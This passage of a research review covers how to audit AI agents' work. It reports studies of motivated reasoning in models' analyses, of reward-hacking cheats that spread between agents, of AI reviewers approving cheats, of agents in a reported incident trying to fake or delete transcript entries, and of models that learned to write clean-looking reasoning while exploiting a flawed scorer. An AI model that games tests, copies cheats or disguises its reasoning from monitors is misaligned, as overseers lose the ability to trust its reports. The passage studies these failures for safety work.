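| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Any good reason to analyze vaccines and alcohol differently should apply to both sets of data. But Gemini and GLM used the flawed analysis more often for the label where it helped give the expected answer, and that label switched between the two datasets. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, which seems about right. The switch is clear for GLM but rests on only a few runs for Gemini, and GPT-5.6 Sol shows no sign of it.

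In data where the exposure did real harm, Claude found the right analysis and then went on to run an average of 4.5 commands when the exposure was labeled vaccination, and 1.1 when it was labeled alcohol. Someone who read the log of a single vaccine run would probably see nothing wrong, because the extra commands would look like diligent checking of a surprising result. The bias appears only in the comparison between labels. A journal could make a similar comparison by renaming the exposure "X" and running the agent again.

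More specific instructions reduced the bias but did not remove it. GLM correctly found harm in 12% of the original vaccine runs, and in 46% when the task specified which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure. It found harm in every alcohol run with every version of the instructions.

### When agents audit agents

If logs are too long for people, other agents will have to read most of them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when agents see one another's work and the verdicts on it. The 17 experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

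Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. It cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from telling agents how the check worked. When told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated without seeing anyone else's work. In a controlled comparison, adding one accepted cheat to the record still raised the rate from 44% to 96%. When the record also said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the rate fell to 68%.

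Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each cheat was then shown to another agent, almost always marked as rejected, and 59 of those 172 agents cheated too. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat isn't enough once other agents have seen it. This experiment alone can't establish that, because it had no comparison group that saw no cheat. In other experiments, the share of agents that cheated with an empty record ranged from zero to 44%, depending on the setup. The reversed audit is better evidence, since most agents still copied a cheat that they knew had lost its approval.

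Agents did not always keep cheating. In one experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 who went on to a second problem cheated. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the difference between models may depend on the task.

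None of these experiments tested whether seeing approved cheats makes a reviewer more lenient, but METR's investigation contains one suggestive example. An agent in the Hugging Face attack had submitted a malicious change to a code repository and given it an innocent description. The first AI analyst to write this up did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found that its analysts often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. METR did not catch them lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

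An auditor that reads a long transcript takes in the agent's excuses along with the evidence. It seems sensible to hide earlier verdicts from the auditor and to use a different model from the one under audit, though even independent judges can disagree about which papers pass. Vaid took the first precaution when counting cheats. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models that did not know each submission's experimental group confirmed them.

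An audit may also do much less good if it comes after other agents have started to build on a result. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning from an honest teammate when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it. Vaid suggests labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops the spread. Removing them entirely would destroy evidence, so a research group could instead move them to an archive that auditors can read but working agents can't.

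### Rewarding clean-looking records

Developers could train agents to produce better records by rewarding them when their records pass an audit, but the agents might learn to make bad experiments look good. There is direct evidence of this for written reasoning.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained a small model on hard math problems with a deliberately flawed scorer that counted any negative answer as correct. A second model checked the reasoning for signs of cheating, and the first model earned an extra reward when the second found none. The first model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. Vaid cites an earlier study with a similar result for coding agents.

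Anwar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a reader can learn. Suppose an ideal reader guesses whether a run cheated, first from the prompt alone and then with the reasoning as well. The gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2*I*),

where *I* is the mutual information between the reasoning and the cheating, given the prompt. This measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about whether the run cheated. If *I* is 0.005 in natural-log units, reading the reasoning can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If honest and dishonest runs produce the same kind of reasoning, *I* is zero and the reader gains nothing, however long and detailed the reasoning is.

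A model's reasoning can become less informative even when training rewards only its outputs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites work in which such training taught models to obscure their reasoning, including on new tasks. However, letting graders see the reasoning may sometimes do little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI models whose graders were accidentally given access to their reasoning during training. OpenAI found no clear damage, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

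It is still unsettled whether the same thing would happen to plans, run logs and result files. An agent rewarded for traceable numbers could earn the reward by keeping accurate files or by writing files that merely satisfy the checker, and training would favor whichever was easier. The Hugging Face agents show that expecting a check can be enough to make agents try to alter their records. They wrongly expected a grader to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to fake or delete entries. Some also warned newcomers not to look at a shortcut to the answer, because seeing it would leave a trace. METR did not investigate how training had produced this behavior.

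Experiments by Anwar and colleagues suggest a better target for training. When they also rewarded reasoning that helped predict the model's output, the model cheated less and its reasoning stayed informative, even though it was still rewarded for satisfying the reader. They also tried rewarding the model whenever the reader reached the correct verdict, including that it had cheated. A developer could do the same with research logs by rewarding an agent when an auditor correctly identifies the flaws in its experiment. This would require projects with known flaws, like those Luo and colleagues built for their audit, and some checks that the developer never uses in training.
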